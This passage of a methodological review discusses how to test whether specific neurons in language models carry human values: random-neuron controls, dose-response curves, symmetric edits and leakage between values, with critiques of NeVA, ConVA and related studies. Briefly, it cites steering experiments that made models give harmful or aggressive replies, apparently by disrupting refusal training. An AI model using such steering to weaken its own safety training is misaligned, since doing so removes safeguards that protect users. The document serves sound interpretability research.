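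Researchers should match the random sets to the candidates using text without value content. If the candidates help the model predict sentences about kindness, silencing them will raise perplexity on those sentences because of their value content. Matching on such text would select random sets that do too much damage, which would hide a real effect.

Silencing two different sets of neurons can also produce the same perplexity but damage different abilities. Silencing 6,000 neurons may weaken many abilities slightly, while silencing 50 candidates may destroy one, such as the use of a rating scale. Also matching the sets on the factual items would address this case. If no random set reproduces the candidates' loss on those items without a much larger rise in perplexity, the candidates probably serve the rating task itself.

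## Dose-response curves

When random neurons are matched to the candidate neurons by damage, the two sets are compared at only one dose. Comparing them at several doses is more informative, because a value and the model's general abilities may start to change at different doses. If the benevolence score changes at a dose that leaves reading and reasoning intact, damage cannot explain the change at that dose.

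### Number of neurons and strength

Researchers can raise the dose by editing more neurons or by changing each neuron more. Selection methods rank neurons, so a larger set usually includes neurons with weaker links to the value. If the curve flattens between 50 and 100 neurons, the second 50 may have little to do with the value. Varying the strength of the edit keeps the set the same, which makes the curve easier to interpret, but strong edits push activations outside their normal range.

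A result from a single dose can usually be read in two ways. If a weak edit has no effect, either the neurons don't matter or the dose was too low. If a strong edit has a large effect, the cause may be the value or damage to the model. For example, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added a direction to the whole residual stream of Qwen3.5-27B, gave the model 313 harmful requests, and counted the replies that were both harmful and coherent. At a strength of 1, all 313 replies were coherent but only one was harmful. Only 63 replies were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at the highest strength, 5, so the count there could not exceed 4 however harmful the model had become.

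Han and colleagues report a similar result for values. They computed value vectors from only the last five tokens of each reply and added them to the residual stream at a strength of 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average target score by 0.96 points for the intrinsic vectors and 1.29 for the prompted ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score by 1.34 and 1.20 points, respectively. They made this comparison at only one strength, so we can't tell whether the vectors point the wrong way in Llama or the dose was too high for it.

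### Four curves on one plot

A dose-response study of value neurons should plot the target value, the non-target values, a measure of competence, and the target score when researchers edit matched random neurons. Imagine that a group amplifies 50 candidate neurons for power and gets these results:

| Factor | Power | Average of other values | Accuracy on factual items | Power, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
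| 1 (unedited) | 2.2 | 4.2 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 94% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 85% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 40% | 2.5 |

Damage is hard to tell apart from amplification for power, because the power score usually starts low and damage raises it, as amplification should. A group that tested only a factor of 7 would report a rise of 1.5 points. But accuracy on factual items falls to 40% at that factor. If guessing gets one item in six right, about 70% of the answers no longer depend on the item. Random ratings would average 3.5, close to the observed score.

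The row for a factor of 2 is much better evidence of a specific effect. Power has risen by 0.8 points, while accuracy has fallen by only one point and the other curves are flat. If an effect is specific, the target value should move first, and in the intended direction. If the edit made the model answer "like me" to everything, the other values would rise along with power. If the neurons served the rating task, accuracy would start to fall as early as power rose. If the random neurons raised power at the same doses, the choice of neurons would not matter.

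The competence curve should come from items built like those in the questionnaire. Each non-target value needs its own curve, because in an average across values, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another.

A score that rises steadily with the dose is weak evidence by itself that the value has changed, because damage also grows with the dose. In the mixture model, if successive doses turn 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the answers into evenly spread random ones, a power score of 2.2 rises to 2.33, 2.46, 2.59 and 2.72, and a benevolence score of 5.4 falls to 5.21, 5.02, 4.83 and 4.64. Both curves are smooth and monotone even though neither underlying value has changed.

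### Equal steps in both directions

If the effect is real and amplifying a set of neurons strengthens a value, silencing them should weaken it. General damage to the model may instead push the score in the same direction in both cases.

For a fair comparison, the two edits need to be the same size. Multiplying an activation m by a factor k changes it by (k − 1)m. A factor of 2 therefore adds m and a factor of 0 subtracts m, so these are equal steps from the normal factor of 1. In general, the mirror of k is 2 − k. From the two scores, researchers can calculate:

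directed effect = (score when amplified − score when reversed) / 2

common shift = (score when amplified + score when reversed) / 2 − baseline

Take two sets of neurons in a model with a baseline score of 3.8:

| | Factor 2 | Factor 0 | Directed effect | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Second set | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Editing the first set of neurons moves the score mainly in the direction of the edit. Silencing or amplifying the second set lowers the score by 0.4. Researchers who only silenced the second set would conclude that it supports the value, while those who only amplified it would conclude that it opposes the value.

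The common shift is harder to measure than the directed effect. If the three scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2, the standard error is 0.14 for the directed effect and 0.24 for the common shift. A measured common shift of −0.2 would then be compatible with no shift.

Some published edits can be paired with an equal and opposite edit. Han and colleagues amplify by a factor of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, so zero ablation of the same neurons would complete the test. They use a factor of 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the opposite edit is a factor of −5, which reverses the sign of every activation and makes it five times as large. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce similar activations, so a factor of 2 or less is better for this test. In NeVA, replacing the strength β with −β reverses every change exactly.

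The calculation assumes that damage shifts the score equally in both directions. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a partial justification. They analyse an idealised model that has learned the probabilities in its training text perfectly, and add α times a fixed direction to its internal state. In effect, this adds αM to the score of each possible next token, where M depends on how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. For small α, the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises in each context by approximately:

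½ × (variance of M) × α²

Since α is squared, its sign does not matter. But the formula holds only near zero. Suppose a direction adds α to the score of one token whose usual probability is 10% and leaves the others alone. The exact rise in loss is ln(0.9 + 0.1e^α) − 0.1α:

| Size of α | Rise in loss, positive α | Rise in loss, negative α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00046 | 0.00044 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
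| 3 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The positive and negative edits do almost equal damage at the smallest dose, but at the largest dose the positive edit does nearly four times as much as the negative one.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U shape around zero in eleven real language models, measured on a million tokens of web text. They edited the whole residual stream, so the symmetry may be weaker when only neurons are edited. The square law is also a reason to test at low doses. If the directed effect is roughly proportional to the dose, halving the dose halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter.

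The symmetry fails most obviously when silencing removes something the model needs and amplifying only adds more of it. Suppose a value scores 5.0 at baseline. Silencing the neurons makes 40% of the answers random, which lowers the score to 4.4, while doubling their activations has no effect. The formulas give a directed effect of 0.3 and a common shift of −0.3, although the model's value has not changed. Researchers could expose the problem by running factual items in both directions, because accuracy would fall only under silencing.

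The limits of the scale can also produce a common shift without any damage. If a benevolence score of 5.4 rises to the maximum of 6.0 under amplification and falls to 4.2 under silencing, the directed effect is 0.9 and the common shift is −0.3. A value that starts near the middle of the scale is easier to test.

A directed effect can still come from a preference for the label "like me" or from general approval, so researchers need to repeat the calculation for every value and for matched random neurons.

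### The curves for ValueLocate and NeVA

Su and colleagues come closest to a two-direction test with random controls. They varied the edit strength γ in four models. Scores for each higher-order value rose with γ when the edits pushed toward that value and fell when they pushed away from it, while the same edits to random neurons made little difference. A shift common to all edits could not produce this pattern.

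Pushing away from a value swaps the roles of the two groups of neurons, but the edits in the two directions differ in strength. At the usual γ of 2, a supporting neuron at the 3% threshold gains only 6% when the edit pushes toward the value, but loses its whole positive activation when the edit pushes away. Doubling its activation would take a γ of 33. Because suppression is fully on at every γ, the curve starts from a model that has already lost the opposing neurons' positive activations.

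With those reservations, the formula for the directed effect can be applied to their G-EVAL scores for Llama-3.1-8B at a γ of 2:

| Higher-order value | Toward the value | Away from the value | Half the difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 1.24 | 3.45 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 1.15 | 3.01 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.64 |

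Half the difference between the amplified and silenced scores is more than one point for every value, on a scale that spans four points. For free-form answers to the PVQ-40, it ranges from 1.05 to 1.36. The shift common to both edits is unknown because the score tables omit the unedited model. If that model's self-enhancement score was 2.6, there was almost no common shift. If it was 3.2, the average of the two edited scores was nearly 0.6 lower.

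Su and colleagues chose their 3% threshold after testing a range of values. As they raised the threshold, they edited fewer neurons and value scores fell. Above 3%, the dose affected value scores but not writing quality, as expected of a specific effect. Below 3%, it affected both, and the writing got worse, possibly because of the editing rule. Lowering the threshold to 1% adds supporting neurons that the edit amplifies by as little as 2%, but it also adds opposing neurons that lose all their positive activation, so most of the extra dose is suppression.

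Yang and colleagues report NeVA's dose-response results for achievement in Llama-3-8B. They varied the share of neurons edited in each layer and the strength β, using 100 questions:

| Share of neurons | Strength | Answers favouring achievement | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 33% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 47% | 98% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| 4% | 0.9 | 63% | 98% |
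| 5% | 0.9 | 64% | 93% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 47% | 99% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 49% | 97% |
| 3% | 1.0 | 61% | 98% |

The effect is close to proportional to the strength β. The rise above 6% is between 50 and 59 percentage points per unit of β at every strength in the table. This fits an edit that pushes the residual stream along one direction in proportion to β. Each percentage is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the small differences between neighbouring strengths mean little.

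Editing more neurons brings diminishing returns. Editing the first 1% raises the share of answers favouring achievement by 27 points, and editing the next 4% adds only 31 more. NeVA edits the neurons with the largest cosines first, so later ones should contribute less. Going from 4% to 5% adds one point, while the share of fluent answers falls by five points.

The lowest doses provide the best evidence in this table. Editing 1% of the neurons raised the target value's share of answers by 27 points and left every answer fluent. But the fluency score covers only grammar, and the sweep has no curves for other values, random neurons or knowledge tests. Yang and colleagues also tested only edits meant to increase the achievement value. Reversing the edit would be easy, but achievement starts at 6%, so its share could fall by at most six points. The reverse edit would be more informative for a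 value favoured in about half of the unedited model's answers.

### Saturation, thresholds and reversals

Dose-response curves are often not straight, and several shapes have more than one explanation.

A curve may flatten because scores have reached the end of the scale. Han and colleagues found that PVQ scores rose linearly with the strength of their value vectors, but scores on a six-point scale can't keep rising. A curve may also flatten because the model has stopped responding to the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength of an added direction grows without limit, a transformer's output comes to depend only on that direction. In the mixture model, every answer would then be empty. If the model answered "very much like me" to every portrait, scores for the target value and the other nine would all level off at the maximum.

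The model's own processing can limit the effect too. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, moved selected neurons' activations toward their values on a question with a different answer. The effect grew until the edit reached full replacement, then levelled off or declined slightly. Reversing the change in activations reversed the effect in all 12 runs. Adding up the neurons' estimated separate effects overpredicted their combined effect. In one experiment, the predicted effect was 7.7 units on the scale of the model's token scores, and the measured effect was 5.7.

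A threshold, where the dose has no effect until it reaches a certain level, may come from how the response is measured. Suppose the unchanged model gives "like me" a probability of 60% and "very much like me" 40%, and each unit of dose adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the higher label. If the researchers record only the most probable label, the recorded answer stays the same until the fifth unit, when it jumps by a full point. The expected score, calculated from the probabilities, rises from the first unit.

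Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that in their idealised model, most tokens become more probable as the dose increases, then less probable as probability concentrates on a few tokens. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than those within it. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in real models. On a questionnaire, the answer "like me" could therefore gain probability at low doses and lose it at higher ones, either because "very much like me" has overtaken it or because the model has begun to write punctuation.

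Judges can also create false peaks. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of evil rose at low doses, dipped, and rose again as the dose increased. The low-dose replies contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of the first peak. If the score for a target value changes at doses too low to reduce competence, the same kind of judging error could be the cause, so researchers should read some of the answers from the lowest doses.

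Changing a single neuron's activation can also have opposite effects at small and large doses. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, small increases in one neuron's activation made the model slightly more likely to answer "Austin" than "the", while large changes in either direction made it much less likely. A test using only large changes would show the decrease and miss the small increase. For some concepts, adding the concept's vector produces the opposite of the intended effect even at small doses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier research that calls these concepts "anti-steerable".

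The most irregular curves come from a study of aggression by Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They selected neurons that respond differently to aggressive and peaceful text in four models. They then either silenced 1% to 10% of the neurons or set them to their average activation on aggressive text, and measured the share of aggressive replies to 75 provocative questions. In most models, this share peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell or levelled off. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B responded most to edits in the middle layers, and Llama-3.1-8B to edits in the early ones.

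In Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of edit increased aggression, from 3% in the unedited model to as much as 36% when they silenced neurons in the middle layers and about 29% when they activated neurons. Entering these peaks into the two formulas gives a directed effect of −3.5 points and a common shift of +29.5. The calculation is rough, because the peaks may come from different doses and the two edits are not equal in size. Still, it suggests that both edits mainly disrupted something that normally keeps the model's replies peaceful, such as its training to refuse, and it is poor evidence that the neurons' activity drives aggression.

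### Choosing a dose

Researchers who try several doses and report the best result will overstate the effect, because the best result is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the true effect is the same at every dose and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.2 points. The best of five results will then exceed the true effect by 0.23 points on average, the best of ten by 0.31, and the best of twenty by 0.37, even if the true effect is zero. When all doses are tested on the same questions, the errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller.

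For the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues report that the share of aggressive replies averaged 21% over all doses and both kinds of edit, with a maximum of 36%. If the true share had been 21% in each of 20 settings, chance alone could have produced a maximum of about 30%. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between doses, but the maximum is a poor estimate of the typical effect.

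This problem is less likely to affect the value studies, but it still could. Han and colleagues chose the strength by limiting how much the MMLU score could drop, so luck on the PVQ had little influence on that choice, although they did use the PVQ to choose the layer. Yang and colleagues list the dose they chose for each value and model, but don't describe using separate questions to choose it. For achievement in Llama-3-8B, they chose a dose that scored 52% even though other doses scored up to 64%, so luck probably did not inflate that result much.

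Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model's output has not clearly degenerated, then choosing the strength below it at which the model expresses the concept most without losing more than a set amount of quality. This procedure suits someone who wants a model to express a value. To test whether neurons carry the value, researchers also need to choose the strength using questions that are not used in the final measurement.

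To make the comparison fair, researchers who choose the best of ten doses for the candidate neurons should also choose the best of ten for every matched random set before calculating the empirical p-value. They can avoid choosing a best dose by fixing a few low doses in advance, testing them in both directions, and fitting a line through the scores. The slope uses every dose, so no single lucky result can determine it.

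## Effects on values that were not targeted

An edit that steadily raises a model's benevolence score, at doses that do no harm, can also raise every other value score. Researchers therefore need to measure all ten values under each edit. They can arrange the changes in an effect matrix, with one row for each targeted value and one column for each measured value. The ten diagonal entries are the effects on the targeted values, and the other 90 are the effects on values that the edit did not target. An average target score, such as the +1.28 for shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, uses only the diagonal entries.

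### Three patterns in the effect matrix

Two edits and four measured values are enough to show the main patterns. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, opposite power and achievement, which are also neighbours. The numbers are hypothetical changes in questionnaire scores.

| Pattern | Target | Universalism | Benevolence | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
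| Specific effect | Benevolence | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Achievement | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Damage or a general shift | Benevolence | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0 |
| | Achievement | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wave around the circle | Benevolence | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| | Achievement | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

If an edit affects only the value it targets, the other values do not change. If it damages the model generally, the values change in the same pattern whichever one is targeted. A third pattern should appear if the edit changes a value and the model's values are related as people's are, in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Raising one value should then also raise its neighbours and lower its opposites, and the largest increase should move around the circle as the target changes.

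A single row can be misleading. Suppose an edit targeting power had only damaged the model. Random answers raise low scores and lower high ones, so the row would read −0.5, −0.7, +0.5, 0, much like a real shift toward power. The damage is visible in the row for benevolence, where power also rises.

Subtracting each column's mean removes a shift that all the edits share. Imagine that every edit causes the damage above and also raises its own target by 0.8:

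| Target | Universalism | Benevolence | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benevolence | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Power | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Column mean | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Before the subtraction, the benevolence edit appears to have almost no effect on benevolence (+0.1), while the power edit looks very strong (+1.3). Afterwards, every diagonal entry is +0.6 and every other entry is −0.2, so the four edits look equally effective, as they should. The diagonal entries are below 0.8 because each column mean includes the effect of the edit that targets that value. Subtracting the column median instead gives exactly 0.8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, but the median works well only if most edits have no specific effect on a given value.

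The subtraction fails if some edits do more damage than others. Suppose none of the four edits changes a value, but the power edit makes 40% of the answers random and each of the other three makes 10% random. After subtracting the column means, the power edit seems to raise power by 0.28 and lower benevolence by 0.39. Researchers can detect this by checking whether each row's changes correlate with the baseline scores, or by using factual items to estimate the damage from each edit separately.

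### Do models share the human structure?

The wave is the right prediction only if a model's values are related to each other as human values are. To test this, Rozen and colleagues gave each model the questionnaire 300 times per type of prompt and calculated how the 19 values correlated across the runs. They drew a map for each model that placed strongly correlated values close together, aligned it with the map for people, and added up the squared distances between matching values, so a sum of zero would be a perfect match. The plain prompt gave sums of 0.42 to 0.92. Telling the model to hold a stated value lowered them to 0.10 to 0.23. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which researchers have looked for value neurons, this instruction reduced the sum from 0.80 to 0.18 at temperature zero.

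Under the plain prompt, the models' answers hardly varied from run to run. Correlations calculated from such small variation are mostly noise, so the poor match with the human pattern does not show that the models' values conflict with it. Instructing a model to hold a value makes its answers vary more, as an edit to value neurons would. With this instruction, the scores in five of the six models followed a wave around the circle, highest for the stated value and lower with distance from it. This is a reason to expect a wave from a successful edit too. But the models may have been using learned information about people who hold the stated value, and an edit might not activate that information.

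Evidence from inside the models is more mixed. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of steering a model toward each of 20 values by changing its residual stream. Four of the methods derive the direction of the change from how activations differ between answers that express a value and answers that don't. The other three optimise the direction itself to make the value-aligned answer more likely. The paper also tested whether values that are neighbours on the circle had the most similar directions. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between the directions' similarity and the similarity predicted by the circle was 0.27 to 0.51 for the first four methods and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other three.

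The activation-based and optimised methods raised the target values by similar amounts. One optimised method improved the choice of value-aligned answers by 9.6 percentage points, and the method with the most human-like directions improved it by 10.0. To compare the effects on other values, Abootorabi and colleagues recorded changes in accuracy in a 20-by-20 matrix, with one row per edit, and subtracted the row and column means. Subtracting a row's mean removes any tendency of that edit to raise every value. They then averaged the remaining effects at each distance on the circle and measured how consistently these declined with distance, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. In Qwen3.5-9B, the four activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the optimised ones 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the optimised methods scored below zero. Methods with similar effects on the target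 values can therefore have very different effects on the others.

Each value had only about 20 test questions, so the individual entries are noisy and only the averages are informative. Human annotators had also assigned several values to many of the source arguments, so neighbouring values may have looked alike partly because they shared examples. In a sample with more single-value arguments, the correlation for the simplest activation-based method fell from 0.46 to 0.32. This is still clearly positive, so overlapping labels do not explain all of the correlation.

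Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced the correlation from 0.46 to 0.24 for the same simple method and from 0.51 to 0.33 for the best one. This is the most important finding for studies of value neurons because most of them use instruction-tuned models, where the circle is less predictive.

A model's values may also be related to each other differently than people's are. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) estimated which values influence which others in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 101 role-play prompts, each combined with 25 edits to internal features. The resulting graphs predicted the side effects of steering better than a graph GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. This result depends on how well GPT-4o turned the theory into a graph, but it is a reason to measure the expected side effects in each model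 instead of inferring them from people.

### How ConVA moves a value

The main study of leakage between values compares NeVA, the neuron method, with a method that edits the whole residual stream. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, introduced that method, ConVA. It trains the same kind of probe as NeVA, on the same 100 pairs of texts per value, and adds just enough of the probe direction to make the probe confident that the text expresses the value. If P₀ is the required probability, the distance to move is:

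ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − W · h − b) / length of W

Suppose W · h + b is −1, so the probe gives a 27% chance that the value is present. If P₀ is 0.9 and W has length 2, then ε = (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. If the probe already gives at least 90%, ConVA adds nothing. ConVA repeats this at every token and in most layers where the probe is accurate, but not in the last five layers.

Jin and colleagues also use a gate, a separate classifier that switches the edit on only for prompts related to values. On four MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% unedited, 45.5% with the full method and 27.2% with the edit but no gate, which is close to guessing.

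Among the ten directions in one middle layer of this model, those within a higher-order group tended to be similar, as the circle predicts, but so were those for security and self-direction, which are opposites on the circle. Similar directions cause leakage directly. If the cosine between two directions is 0.4, moving the stream 1.6 units along one also moves it 0.64 units along the other. NeVA can cause leakage in the same way, because its edits also push the stream toward a probe direction.

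### NeVA's leakage ratios

To measure leakage in Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues applied each of the ten edits in turn, put all ten sets of 100 questions to the edited model, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers as before. (*Value Leakage* (2026) uses the same term for something else: a model's own values influencing its answer against the user's wishes.) For an edit that targets value i and a measured value j, they define:

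leakage = the larger of 0 and (share favouring j after editing i − share favouring j in the unedited model)

normalised leakage ratio = leakage / (rise in j when the edit targets j itself)

For example, the security edit had a ratio of 0.80 for achievement. The achievement edit itself raised the share by 46 points, from 6% to 52%, so the security edit raised it by about 37 points, to 43%.

Averaged over the 90 pairs of different values, the published ratio is 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA, so NeVA's is about 40% lower. The entries in the full matrix in the paper's appendix average to the same figure for NeVA but to only 0.58 for ConVA, which would make the reduction 31%. Seven of ConVA's nine ratios for stimulation are also exactly 0.75, although they come from seven different edits.

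The normalisation also disadvantages ConVA. If two methods each raise hedonism by 10 points as a side effect, but one can raise it by 40 points when targeting it and the other by only 5, their ratios are 0.25 and 2. ConVA's ratios reach 2.50 for hedonism and 3.25 for conformity, and Yang and colleagues describe its gain on conformity as limited or even negligible. These two measured values contribute 44% of ConVA's total. Without them, the averages are 0.41 for ConVA and 0.39 for NeVA.

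In percentage points, NeVA can leak more than ConVA. ConVA raised achievement from 6% to 28% when it targeted achievement. Multiplying the ratios by each method's gain shows that edits for other values raised achievement by about 12 points on average with NeVA and 8 with ConVA. A fairer comparison would first adjust the doses so that both methods raised the target equally. NeVA with 1% of neurons raised achievement to 33%, close to ConVA's 28%, but Yang and colleagues do not report leakage at that dose.

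They also left out ConVA's gate so that the edit would apply to every prompt. If the gate responds specifically to the target value, it would have prevented the edit on many questions about other values, and the complete method would affect those values less than the version they tested.

### Decreases, noise and the judge

The measure counts decreases as zero, so it can't distinguish an edit that leaves other values unchanged from one that lowers them all. NeVA's power edit has a ratio of 0.00 for all nine other values. The edit may have isolated power very well, or it may have made the model less likely to favour universalism and benevolence, as the circle predicts. The signed changes would show which of these happened.

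Random error also adds to measured leakage, because only upward errors count. If an edit has no effect on a value but the measured change has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average leakage is 1.6 points. The ratio of leakage to gain is then negligible if the gain is 46 points, but 0.4 if the gain is 4 points.

The judge could produce leakage too. It scores balanced answers as failures, and the unedited model often lists pros and cons, so an edit that makes the model take sides can raise the scores for several values at once. In the questions printed in the paper, such as whether David should help his friend move, answering yes expresses the value. A model that began to say yes to everything would therefore appear to gain all ten values. This could explain why the achievement edit raised benevolence 79% as much as the benevolence edit did, even though the two values are opposites.

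The model's readiness to say yes can't explain the whole matrix, since the power and hedonism edits had almost no effect on other values. But benevolence rises under most edits. The other nine edits raise it on average by 77% as much as the benevolence edit does, so only about a quarter of that edit's effect is clearly due to targeting benevolence. The 77% may be an underestimate, because any decreases would lower the average. The corresponding average for stimulation is 21%. Researchers could reduce the problem by reversing the options in half the questions and reporting how often the model takes a side.

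The wording of the judge's prompt may also have affected the results. In the only example the paper prints, the judge must decide whether an answer favours achievement "or reflects a strong preference for security". If the judge said yes to either preference, security edits would appear to affect achievement even if they changed only security. Security edits do have the largest average ratio in NeVA's matrix, 0.74. The prompts for the other values may be worded differently.

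### Does leakage stay close to the target?

Yang and colleagues also measure where leakage comes from. For each higher-order group, they add up the leakage that its values receive and calculate the share that comes from edits within the same group, which they call the normalised group leakage ratio. A high ratio means that the values in a group mostly affect one another.

The baseline for these shares is what they would be if leakage were spread evenly over the nine other values. For a value in a group of three, two of those nine are in the same group, so the expected share is 2/9, or 22%. For a value in a group of two, it is 11%. The table counts hedonism under openness to change. Its last column gives the range that the paper's full NeVA matrix allows for each group's share, which is a weighted average of its members' shares and so must fall between the lowest and highest of them.

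| Group | Even spread | ConVA, published | NeVA, published | NeVA, range from the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 22% | 34% | 63% | 28–43% |
| Self-enhancement | 11% | 21% | 57% | 0–38% |
| Self-transcendence | 11% | 28% | 61% | 20–22% |
| Conservation | 22% | 24% | 57% | 39–60% |

Of the published shares, only NeVA's for conservation falls within its range. Grouping hedonism with self-enhancement doesn't bring the others closer to their ranges. Counting each target's own gain as leakage raises the range for self-transcendence to 30–38%, still far below the published 61%. The published shares must come from a different calculation or contain an error, so the claim that most leakage stays within the target's group is doubtful.

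The full matrix does support a weaker claim. Averaging its ratios by distance around the circle gives:

| Steps between the two values | NeVA | ConVA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 5 (opposite) | 0.22 | 0.66 |

NeVA's leakage is about three times as large between neighbouring values as between opposite ones. ConVA's leakage falls and then rises again as the values get further apart. Damage to the model or a general readiness to take sides would not produce NeVA's pattern, so this is some of the best evidence that its edits affect something related to the values' content. However, it is only half of the expected pattern, because the matrix can't show whether opposite values fell. Some of the larger ratios are also hard to reconcile with control over single values. The universalism edit raised benevolence 1.4 times as much as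 the benevolence edit did, and the achievement edit raised power 1.24 times as much as the power edit did.

### Drift toward extraversion

A related experiment on personality shows that edits aimed at other traits can shift a model's classifications toward a single trait. Harada and Hamada, working mainly with Llama-3-8B, edited neurons to promote one Big Five trait and recorded how often the model's classification of a statement moved to that trait (targeted success) or to a third trait, neither the promoted one nor the one the statement belongs to (spillover).

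They first measured the effect of the edits with a probe on the residual stream, using only statements the probe had classified correctly before the edit. In the layer where the probe was most accurate, they set the top 30% of neurons for the promoted trait to very high activations, set the top 30% for the statement's own trait to very low activations, or did both. Raising activations alone shifted the probe's classifications toward the promoted trait, with little effect on other traits. Doing both worked best, with success rates above 0.8 for some traits.

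Lowering activations alone mostly scattered the classifications. If the changed labels had spread evenly over the four remaining traits, targeted success would have been a third of spillover. It was about a quarter, so removing evidence for one trait did not steer the probe toward any particular other trait.

The model's own labels were harder to control. The researchers edited 30% of the neurons across the whole model, and the success rate was at most about 50%. Editing only the single layer had almost no effect. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. Edits for agreeableness and negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and edits for conscientiousness and open-mindedness had little effect.

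In an effect matrix, this drift would appear as high values in the extraversion column across several rows. Suppose 30% of labels become "extraversion" whichever trait is targeted, and the extraversion edit succeeds 50% of the time. Only 20 percentage points of that success would then be specific to the extraversion neurons.

Harada and Hamada suggest that the edits activate circuitry that extraversion shares with other traits, because its neurons overlapped more with those of several other traits. But every pair of traits shared far fewer neurons than random selection would produce, so shared neurons can explain only part of the drift. The model may also default to the label "extraversion" when an edit disrupts it. Setting a random 30% of neurons to similarly extreme levels would test this, but the paper reports no such control. It also reports no competence check and no test on statements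 other than the 60 used for selection.

The researchers prompted the model to classify statements, so the results provide little evidence about its own personality. To test self-description, they could have asked the model how well each statement described it and measured all five traits under every edit.

### Neighbouring values: side effect or expected result?

Researchers disagree about whether an increase in a neighbouring value is a fault. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) treat any unintended change, even a welcome one, as a drawback because it makes the intervention less precise. They studied prompting and fine-tuning rather than edits to neurons. One of their measures divides the average change in each non-target value by the size of the change in the target, so the result is positive for an increase and negative for a decrease. Another measures how strongly changes in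 different values correlate across situations.

This view makes sense for someone who wants to control a model. A company that makes a tutoring assistant more achievement-oriented may not want it to recommend seeking power over classmates. Such advice would still be a side effect, even if psychological theory predicts it because achievement and power are closely related values.

The opposite view draws on studies of how people's values change. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) gave people feedback that made them dissatisfied with how much they held certain values, a procedure known to make those values more important. Compatible values that the feedback had not mentioned also became more important, opposing values became less important, and those at right angles on the circle did not change. Behaviour followed a similar pattern in another experiment.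 Reminding participants of achievement made them do better at a puzzle and help the experimenter less, while reminding them of benevolence had the opposite effects.

If a model's values are related to each other as human values are, an edit that raised benevolence without changing universalism would be suspicious, because it might have changed only the model's response to words such as "friend" and "loyal". Abootorabi and colleagues therefore treat increases in neighbouring values and decreases in opposing ones as signs of success. Chen and Shen would count both as unwanted side effects, even though they too found that values tended to move together in ways consistent with the human structure. Yang and colleagues try to reduce leakage but accept that some of it, especially within a higher-order group, reflects how the values are related.

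Precise control over a value is a poor test of whether neurons carry it, because these are separate questions. A rise in neighbouring values is still only weak evidence that the neurons carry the targeted value, since neurons for general concern about others, or for approval, could raise both benevolence and universalism. A fall in opposing values is more informative if it appears in the raw scores. When one value rises, the centred scores of the others fall automatically. Similarly, if a question makes the model choose between benevolence and achievement, one score must fall when the other rises.

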